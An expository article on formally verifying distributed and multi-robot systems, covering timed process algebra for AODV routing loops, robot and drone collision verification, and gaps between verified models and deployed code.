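AWN, the calculus used to prove that the AODV routing protocol never forms loops, has no clocks. *A Timed Process Algebra for Wireless Networks with an Application in Routing* (Bres, van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2016) adds them. In the timed version, T-AWN, each process has an integer clock, and all clocks advance together in a step called *tick*. Only transmissions take time. For example, a broadcast lasts between LB and LB + ΔB ticks. The clocks advance only when no process can take an instantaneous step, such as a computation. A node receives a message when the transmission ends, if it stayed in range throughout.

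Blocking has worse consequences in a timed model. If a busy receiver holds up a sender at the end of its transmission, the sender can neither finish nor let time pass, so every clock in the network stops. Bres and colleagues call this a *time deadlock*. To avoid it, they either require every node to be input-enabled or let busy nodes ignore messages.

Adding transmission times does not affect the earlier proof. Bres and colleagues showed that every run of the same specification in T-AWN has a matching run in the untimed model, so the untimed model's invariants still hold. The loops arise because AODV's routing information expires, which the untimed model left out.

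Suppose that s reaches d through a, the link from a to d breaks, and s is not notified. Node a marks its own route as invalid and raises the sequence number so that it will reject older information about d. If a then deletes this entry while s still has its route, a loses the number. When a next requests a route to d, s can offer its old route through a. The two nodes then send packets for d back and forth. Bres and colleagues give timing conditions for a repaired version and prove that it is loop-free.

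### Five robots on a grid

Models of routing protocols need clocks but not positions. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) modelled both time and position for five robots whose paths cross in a room with obstacles.

In Timed Rebeca, each agent has its own state and a queue of messages, which it handles one at a time. The keyword *delay* makes handling a message take time, *after* makes a message arrive later, and *deadline* makes it expire. ROS 2 programs are also made of components that exchange messages, so translation between the two is fairly direct. The model has one agent per robot and a map server that plans paths and sends each robot a simulated laser scan every 100 ms, with a deadline of 105 ms.

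Motion needs more work, because a model checker can't search infinitely many positions:

- **Position.** The map is a 50 × 50 grid of cells 0.255 m wide, and a robot is always at the centre of a cell.
- **Direction.** A robot faces one of eight directions, 45° apart.
- **Sensing.** Laser beams are 2° apart. Beams 3° apart could miss objects, and beams 1° apart overlapped.
- **Time.** The model has no regular tick. When a robot sets off for the next cell, the model divides the distance by the speed and schedules the arrival. At 0.5 m/s this takes 0.51 s, or 0.72 s diagonally. The ROS 2 simulation, which updates positions every 5 to 10 ms, needs at least 50 updates for the same step.

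Two rules keep the model close to the simulation. The cell width must be less than the robot's length divided by √2, so that even a diagonal step is shorter than the robot. Otherwise, two robots could pass through each other between steps. For robots 0.4 m long, the limit is 0.283 m. Each step must also take more than twice as long as the interval between scans, which limits the speed to 1.275 m/s when scans are 100 ms apart.

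Trinh and colleagues checked that robots never collide, deadlock or repeatedly fail to find a way around an obstruction. They also checked that all robots reach their destinations on at least one run, which shows that arrival is possible but not certain. They then ran the ROS 2 code five times for each of six configurations.

| Configuration | Result of model checking | States searched | Simulations that failed |
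|---|---|---|---|
| Three with differing speeds and waiting times, 100 ms scans | no violation | 15,747 to 20,554 | 0 of 15 |
| All robots at 0.9 m/s, 140 ms scans | collision | 3,074 | 3 of 5 |
| All robots at 0.5 m/s with the same waiting time, 100 ms scans | collision | 6,816 | 2 of 5 |
| Speeds from 0.6 to 1.0 m/s, 140 ms scans | collision | 1,740 | 5 of 5 |

The configuration with every robot at 0.5 m/s follows both rules, which make the model accurate, but it is still unsafe. Trinh and colleagues explain that identical robots tend to reach crossings at the same time.

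The agreement is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Five successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. Trinh and colleagues also made the grid finer whenever the simulation showed a collision that the model had missed, so some of the agreement comes from adjusting the model to match the simulation. Both programs use the same algorithms, and neither involves physical robots.

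The robots don't communicate with one another, and in the published outline of the model, scans and paths reach them without delay. The study therefore tests motion and sensing much more than communication. With ten robots on a larger map, the checker generated 434,615 states, and adding robots or lengthening their paths exhausted a laptop's 16 GB of memory.

### Collision checks that depend on the radio

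The drones in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* avoid one another by exchanging messages. Every 0.5 s, each drone broadcasts a box containing the region it could reach in the next 4 s, allowing for 1.5 m of GPS error. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers. Computing the box in many small time steps makes it tighter but takes longer. In one test, two drones' boxes overlapped after 1 ms of computing but not after 50 ms, so a slow computer causes unnecessary stops.

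The drones detected all 140 collisions that the researchers tried to force, on average 3.2 s before impact. This is good evidence, although a failure rate of about 2 percent could still produce no failures in 140 attempts.

The researchers chose the timing to tolerate lost messages. If 40 percent are lost, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. They wanted five messages to fit within the 4 s horizon T, and derived a sending period of (τ + T)/4, where τ is the transmission delay. But a longer delay leaves less time to send the messages, so τ should be subtracted from T, not added. With a delay of 0.5 s, the period should be at most 0.875 s instead of 1.125 s, and even then the fifth message arrives just as the drones collide. The period they used, 0.5 s, is safer because the fifth message arrives 1.5 s before the collision.

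The 1 percent figure also depends on losses being independent, but radio losses often come in bursts. Some messages were also very late, and the slowest in the second phase of flights took 2.8 s, which left only 1.2 s before the box expired.

A drone that hears nothing keeps flying, so silence has the same effect as an all-clear. Braking after any missed message would be safer but impractical, because with seven neighbours and 40 percent message loss, a drone hears from all of them in only 3 percent of periods.

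Larger swarms make this worse. Eight drones send a total of 16 boxes a second, and a hundred would send 200 over the same radio channel. The researchers expect congestion to become a problem long before the onboard computers do, and suggest giving each drone its own time slot. All their swarm flights had eight drones, so the practical limit is unknown.

### Proofs about continuous motion

A proof that handles motion directly doesn't need a grid. Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer (2023) developed a logic for programs that combine ordinary computation, differential equations and messages in *Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs*. For example, {x′ = v} lets position x change continuously at speed v for any length of time. Sending and receiving are instantaneous handshakes. Parallel programs share a global clock but no other state.

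The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every run of program α. Since a run may stop at any moment, a proof of [α]ψ for a moving car covers every instant of the motion.

Their example is a two-car convoy, the smallest case of a *platoon*, a line of vehicles that follow one another closely and coordinate by radio. The leader can change its speed v_l to any value from 0 to V, and the message that announces the change may be lost. It also sends its position at least every ε seconds, and these messages always arrive. The follower obeys two rules:

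- When it receives a position, it computes the distance d to the leader. If d ≤ εV, it chooses a speed below d/ε.
- When it receives a speed, it adopts it only if the last known distance was greater than εV.

Suppose V = 20 m/s and ε = 0.5 s, so εV = 10 m. When the follower is 8 m behind the leader, it has to stay below 16 m/s so that it cannot cover the 8 m before the next position arrives. If the leader now announces 20 m/s, the follower ignores the message. If the follower accepted it, the leader could stop right afterwards, the message about stopping could be lost, and the follower would drive 10 m before the next position arrived, hitting the leader.

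Writing x_f and v_f for the follower's position and speed, and x_l for the leader's position, the theorem is:

ε ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ v_f ≤ d/ε ∧ v_f ≤ V ∧ x_f + d < x_l → [follower ∥ leader] x_f < x_l

In words, if the cars start far enough apart for the follower's speed, they never collide.

The logic lets a verifier prove facts about each car separately. The formula [α]_{A,C} ψ adds an assumption A about the messages α receives and a commitment C about those it sends. For instance, the leader can commit to announcing only speeds between 0 and V, and the proof for the follower can assume this. Combining the proofs avoids checking every interleaving of the two cars' steps. The argument could extend to a longer platoon if each follower also sent its position to the car behind, since each follower's speed stays between 0 and V.

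The proof covers every moment of the motion, but it uses a simplified model in which cars change speed instantly and have no length. If the follower brakes at 6 m/s² and the leader can stop instantly, the follower's safe speed 8 m behind the leader is about 7.2 m/s rather than 16 m/s. The theorem also depends on position updates never failing, which the drones' radios could not have guaranteed.

### What discretising space and time can hide

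A model that samples positions only at certain moments can miss what happens in between. Suppose the two vehicles from the first example are each 4 m long, and a model checks every 0.5 s whether they overlap. If their centres are 45 m apart at one check, they are 35, 25, 15 and 5 m apart at the next four, and 5 m apart again at the fifth, having passed through each other. The model does not detect the collision because the vehicles overlap only between checks.

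Trinh and colleagues' rule about cell width prevents this, and they state that it guarantees that every collision between cells is detected. It does not cover corners that clip each other. Suppose robot A drives east from cell (0, 0) to (1, 0) while B drives north from (2, 1) to (2, 2). Before the step, the robots' centres are 0.51 m apart from east to west, and after it they are 0.51 m apart from north to south. Robots 0.4 m wide do not overlap in either position. Halfway through, the centres are only 0.38 m apart in both directions, so the corners overlap by almost 2 cm. If B arrives just before A, the paper's overlap test does not register a collision. The test adds a 2 cm safety margin around each robot, and a 6 cm margin would catch this case.

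Discrete time has similar gaps. T-AWN deliberately ignores any break in a link that begins and ends within one tick. Rounding can also make events appear simultaneous when their order matters. *Knowledge in multi-robot systems* (Cignarale, Felber and Hummes Flores, 2025) describes robots that repeatedly look around, compute and move. A robot that looks just before another moves learns something different from one that looks just after. The paper therefore gives each robot its own time axis and represents a run as a path through the resulting space. This path records the order of looks and moves.

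Making the grid or the tick finer shrinks these gaps but adds states. The drones' boxes avoid the problem by covering every position a drone could occupy between checks, but they sometimes overlap when the drones would have missed each other. A proof can also connect discrete and continuous models. Trinh and colleagues cite work that used the proof assistant Coq to show that a discrete and a continuous model of robot movement can each simulate the other. They had no such proof for their own model and relied on spot checks against the simulation.

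## When a verified model meets the deployed system

The robots that can clip corners between two checks illustrate a general problem. Verification tells an engineer about a model, but what matters is the deployed system. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. The model includes everything that affects the property.
2. The property expresses what people want from the system.
3. The code behaves as the model does.
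4. The network, the hardware and the other agents meet the model's assumptions.

If all four premises are true and the verification contains no mistakes, the deployed system has the property. An engineer who thinks each premise independently has a 90 percent chance of being true should put the chance that all four are true at about 66 percent. If a premise is false, the proof no longer shows that the deployed system has the property, though the system may still have it.

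### Proofs that left out part of AODV

A *routing loop* occurs when nodes' routing tables send packets for some destination round in a circle. According to the AODV standard, sequence numbers prevent loops "at all times", and at least two published proofs supported this claim. But van Glabbeek, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Numbers Do Not Guarantee Loop Freedom*, showed that neither proof covers the whole protocol.

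One proof, which a draft of AODVv2 cited as its justification, assumes that all the nodes on a loop learned their routes from the same reply, sent by the destination. The other used the proof assistant Isabelle, but its model left out *intermediate replies*, which come from nodes other than the destination. Isabelle could check the reasoning about this model but not whether the model was complete.

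The loop that van Glabbeek and colleagues found needs two intermediate replies. It involves four nodes, S, X, D and A:

1. A delayed request from S for a route to D reaches A, which has a route to D and answers. A's route to S goes through D, so the reply passes through D. D then records a route to itself through A, with sequence number 2.
2. The link between D and A breaks, but D does not notice yet. D searches for X, and its request carries D's new sequence number, 3. S records that D is one hop away, and X records that D is two hops away through S, both with number 3.
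3. D notices the broken link and marks every route through A as broken, including the one to itself. It raises that route's number from 2 to 3 and sends S an error message. S marks its own route to D as broken, with number 3. The link between S and X is down at this moment.
4. The link between S and X returns, and S loses its link to D. S asks for a route to D with a number of at least 3. X's old route qualifies, so X answers, and S records that it can reach D through X.

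S now sends packets for D to X, and X sends them back to S. An error message normally carries a higher number than the routes it cancels, which stops nodes like X from answering. This protection failed because D had an outdated route to itself.

*A Rigorous Analysis of AODV and its Variants* (Höfner, van Glabbeek and colleagues, 2015) gives a proof of loop freedom that covers intermediate replies. Suppose a node has a valid route to d whose next hop is n, and n is not d but also has a valid route to d. The invariant is that n's route has a higher sequence number, or the same sequence number and fewer hops. Around a loop, the sequence numbers could never fall, so they would all be equal. The hop count would then fall at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

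The same invariant is false for broken routes, although an analysis of an early draft had proposed it for them too. If s, a and d are in a line and s loses its link to a, s raises its number for d from 1 to 2 while a still has 1. Höfner and colleagues therefore subtract one from the number of a broken route, unless the number is 0, which stands for "unknown". They proved that this adjusted number never falls from a node to its next hop, and used the result to prove the invariant for valid routes.

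Their model still has no clock, but *A Timed Process Algebra for Wireless Networks* (2016) showed that the only routing loops the model misses are those caused by early route expiry, described earlier.

### Attackers with a channel the model lacked

Omissions are especially dangerous in security, because attackers can look for them. Fokkink and van Glabbeek give the example of Ariadne, a routing protocol meant to resist malicious nodes. After finding attacks on it, researchers proposed a new version, endairA (Ariadne backwards), in which every intermediate node signs the route reply, and proved it correct in a mathematical model.

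Another group then found an attack in which malicious nodes pass data, such as signatures, to each other over links that do not officially exist. The proof did not cover these *hidden channels*. A later analysis with AVISPA, a model checker for security protocols, missed the attack even though it was already known. Its model had no hidden channels either, so the attack was not among the model's runs and more computing time would not have found it.

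Whether a tool finds flaws may also depend on how the analyst uses it. Researchers repaired ARAN, another secure routing protocol, after finding an attack. One AVISPA analysis of the repaired version found no flaws, but a later analysis with the same tool found attacks on ARAN that prevent nodes from discovering routes or tamper with existing ones.

### Properties that allow the wrong behaviour

For AODV, "loop-free" means that the routing tables never contain a cycle at any one moment. Packets may still travel in circles, and van Glabbeek and colleagues chose not to rule this out because it can happen harmlessly while links keep changing. A protocol that never finds a route is also loop-free, so the proof is compatible with AODV's failures to deliver packets.

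Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for gaps in three systems whose code comes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service in agreement on several servers. Chapar is a data store that promises *causal consistency*, which means that a client who sees an effect also sees its cause. They found 16 bugs:

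- 2 in specifications;
- 3 in verification tools;
- 11 in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

One specification bug concerned repeated requests. IronFleet's servers recognise a duplicate request and carry it out only once, but the specification did not require this, so a server that met it could still, for example, charge a customer twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. They added a comment to the code saying so.

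Chapar had a simpler bug in a sample client that was supposed to check that anyone who sees a post about a new photo also sees the photo. The programmer instead checked that the post was not empty, inside a branch that runs only when the post is not empty, so the check could never fail.

Verifiers can look for such mistakes by deliberately breaking a program and checking whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of code. It needed an average of 18 attempts in one IronFleet function, and 8,015 in another, to find a change that removed the protection against duplicates and still passed. This method can reveal code behaviour that the specification doesn't require, but not a requirement that nobody thought of.

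### One standard, 5,184 readings

The AODV model and the programs that implement AODV are all based on the same English document, RFC 3561. If the document is ambiguous, a model and a program can both follow it and still differ.

*A Process Algebra for Wireless Mesh Networks* lists ten ambiguities and contradictions in the standard it models. One concerns an error message whose sequence number is lower than the one in the receiver's table. The receiver copies the lower number under one section and ignores the message under another. Höfner and colleagues list eight ways to resolve this. Only two comply with the text, and both allow loops, so the loop-free model had to depart from the standard.

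Combining the possible resolutions of all ten gives 5,184 readings. Only 178 (3.4 percent) are loop-free and have no other major flaw. This figure exaggerates the danger, because one bad choice rules out every combination that contains it, and a sensible programmer would avoid some of the bad choices. For example, several readings allow sequence numbers to go down, which defeats their purpose.

Van Glabbeek and colleagues checked five open-source implementations:

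| Implementation | Update about a neighbour without a sequence number | Routes from a node to itself | Can it loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AODV-UU | takes the new route, keeps the old number | never stored | no |
| Kernel-AODV | ignores it | only the trivial one, with zero hops | no |
| AODV-UIUC | resets the number to 0 | any | yes |
| AODV-UCSB | resets the number to 0 | any | yes |
| AODV-ns2 | ignores it | any | yes |

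Resetting a sequence number to 0 makes every old route look fresh, including one that leads back to the node itself. AODV-ns2 forms routing loops in much the same way as the four-node example. Van Glabbeek and colleagues reproduced that example in the simulator after changing the program to raise its sequence numbers by one, as in the standard, instead of by two. A similar loop exists in the unmodified program.

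The three programs that can loop follow early drafts of AODV, so they are weaker evidence about the final standard. But researchers often simulate the protocol with AODV-ns2, so some published performance figures may describe a version of AODV that can loop.

Even a proof about the code itself may not cover everything that can go wrong when the code runs. One function in Verdi was proved correct and automatically translated into OCaml, but the proof did not cover memory use. The function calls itself once for each missing log entry, so when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed.

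### Networks that break the assumptions

Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose and duplicate messages. Fonseca and colleagues constructed this run:

1. Client A sets a value to "NA" and then changes it to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" elsewhere.
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to client C's server, which applies it again.
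4. C reads "Reply", then looks for the request and finds "NA".

C has seen the effect without its cause, which causal consistency forbids. A single lost message also made the receiving server hold back every later update that depended on it. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds whenever the network has the assumed properties. They were right about the theorem, but the deployed program did not provide those properties. AWN's assumption that a sender always knows whether its message arrived could fail in a deployed system in the same way.

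Assumptions about disk storage also failed. Verdi's shim deleted its old saved state before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Of the 11 shim bugs, 9 could crash or hang a server, and 5 involved communication.

The tools that check proofs also need to work. IronFleet came with a prover that crashed because its package contained incompatible libraries. Another tool then misinterpreted the crash report and accepted every program, including those with false assertions. Both bugs were outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

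Most of the bugs from this study were in ordinary code that nobody had verified, although *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) describes them as errors in formal specifications and proofs. The paper is right that they were not in the original protocols. Its stronger criticism is that none of the three projects reported finding a bug in the original protocols or their existing implementations.

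### Flaws that verification caught

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months studying the three verified systems, looked specifically for protocol bugs and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra, and found protocol bugs in each, 12 in all. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users to report problems. Still, these protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so the absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked. A bug can survive in a verified component only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake.

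Verification has also changed protocols. Researchers used a model checker to find an attack on the routing protocol OSPF that puts nonexistent links in routing tables, and most router vendors then issued patches.

AODVv2 changed several times in response to such work. Namjoshi and Trefler (2015), in *Loop Freedom in AODVv2*, found a loop in draft 04 while trying to prove that there was none. In that draft, a node whose route had broken would accept any replacement, however long. It could then switch to a shorter route from an old, delayed message that led back through the node itself. They proposed accepting only routes no worse than the broken one, and the designers adopted this in draft 05.

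The designers later let nodes keep several unconfirmed routes to one destination. In *An Efficient Loop-free Version of AODVv2*, Yousefi and Ghassemi (2017) used a model checker to find a loop this change allowed in draft 11. Two neighbours hear the same request and repeat it, and each stores the other as a spare route back to the sender. If the sender moves away, each tries the spare route, gets an acknowledgement and confirms it. The designers tightened the rule, but Yousefi and Ghassemi found another loop in draft 13 and, after further restrictions, another in draft 16.

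Fokkink and van Glabbeek count such findings as changes to the official AODV standard, but most of them changed drafts, and another draft later replaced the working group's version (Perkins, Ratliff and colleagues, 2015, *Ad Hoc On-demand Distance Vector (AODVv2) Routing*). The designers still fixed the flaws when it was easiest to do so. The proof of the corrected draft 04 soon went out of date, because it did not cover the new feature. In *manet Loops Specification*, a message to the working group, van Glabbeek wrote that AODVv2 had dealt with the flaws his group had found in AODV, but that only a formal proof could show it to be loop-free.

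### Stating the assumptions

The easiest remedy is to write down what the proof assumes. In AODVv2, a node deletes an old route after a timer expires, and Namjoshi and Trefler showed that routing loops can form if the timer is too short. If the timer is set to 4 time units and a message takes 10 to arrive, a node can delete its route and then accept an outdated one from the late message.

Their proof has no timers and instead assumes that a node deletes a route only when no other node uses it and none of the node's own messages are still in transit. An implementer therefore knows what the timer must achieve, which is more useful than a recommended number of seconds. But no single node can observe whether the condition holds, so the implementer has to estimate the longest delay in the network.

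### Conformance testing

In *conformance testing*, a tester sends inputs to a program, records its outputs and checks whether a formal model allows them. A test can pass, fail or be *inconclusive*.

Suppose a tester asks an AODV node for a route to d and gets no reply. The program may be faulty, or a link on the way to d may have broken. If the model lets nodes move freely, links can break at any time, so the model allows the missing reply and the tester cannot conclude that the program is faulty. This freedom of movement makes a safety proof more general, but it also makes the model a weaker standard for testing.

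Fokkink and van Glabbeek describe a test of an implementation of the routing protocol DSR. The researchers merged nodes on the same paths into a small representative network to make the results easier to interpret. Many verdicts remained inconclusive because the nodes could move in so many ways.

### Run-time monitoring

A monitor observes a system while it runs. Researchers have monitored an implementation of the routing protocol OLSR by comparing its inputs and outputs with a model, without sending it any test messages. This method checks the actual code on the real network, including in situations that testers might not have anticipated.

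Like a tester, a monitor can observe safety violations but not liveness violations, and some safety violations are hard to detect from a single node. In the loop between S and X, each table entry looks normal on its own, so the monitor has to compare tables recorded at both nodes at nearly the same moment. If it looks for packets that circle between nodes instead, it will raise false alarms when links are changing.

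Detection is useful only if the system can still do something safe. The drones described earlier can brake when their predicted positions overlap, but a server cannot retract a wrong answer it has already returned. A gate such as Concordat's rejects a forbidden tool call before it takes effect, although it cannot check whether what a language model writes is true.

### Machine-checked code

Proofs about the code itself remove the gap between the model and the program, and verifying more of the system leaves fewer places for mistakes. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no shim bugs. Its developers had proved that every message fits into a network packet, while Verdi's servers crashed or stopped responding because some messages were too large.

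The specification, the tools and the remaining shim still need testing. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts, including a program that reorders and duplicates network messages and makes disk operations fail. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They can ignore the verified code, so there is much less to test than in an ordinary system.

The main obstacle to proving that a deployed system follows its verified model is the amount of work required. *S-Bus* (2026), which presents a system for coordinating language-model agents that share data, estimates that IronFleet's proofs took more than ten person-years. The S-Bus developers checked small cases exhaustively and proved the abstract algorithm correct for any size. They also proved lemmas about data types that mirror those in their Rust program. They left the proof that the program follows the algorithm to future work,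 partly because the verification tool they would need does not yet fully support the kind of concurrent Rust they used.

Many companies, including the developers of the databases TiDB and CockroachDB, publish formal specifications without proving that their code follows them. In *finding bugs in raft implementations*, Antithesis, which sells a testing tool, reports bugs in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, even though Raft has a formal specification. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but it also credits the specification with preventing far more bugs than remain. The specification covers only the core of the protocol, so programmers have to design the rest themselves.
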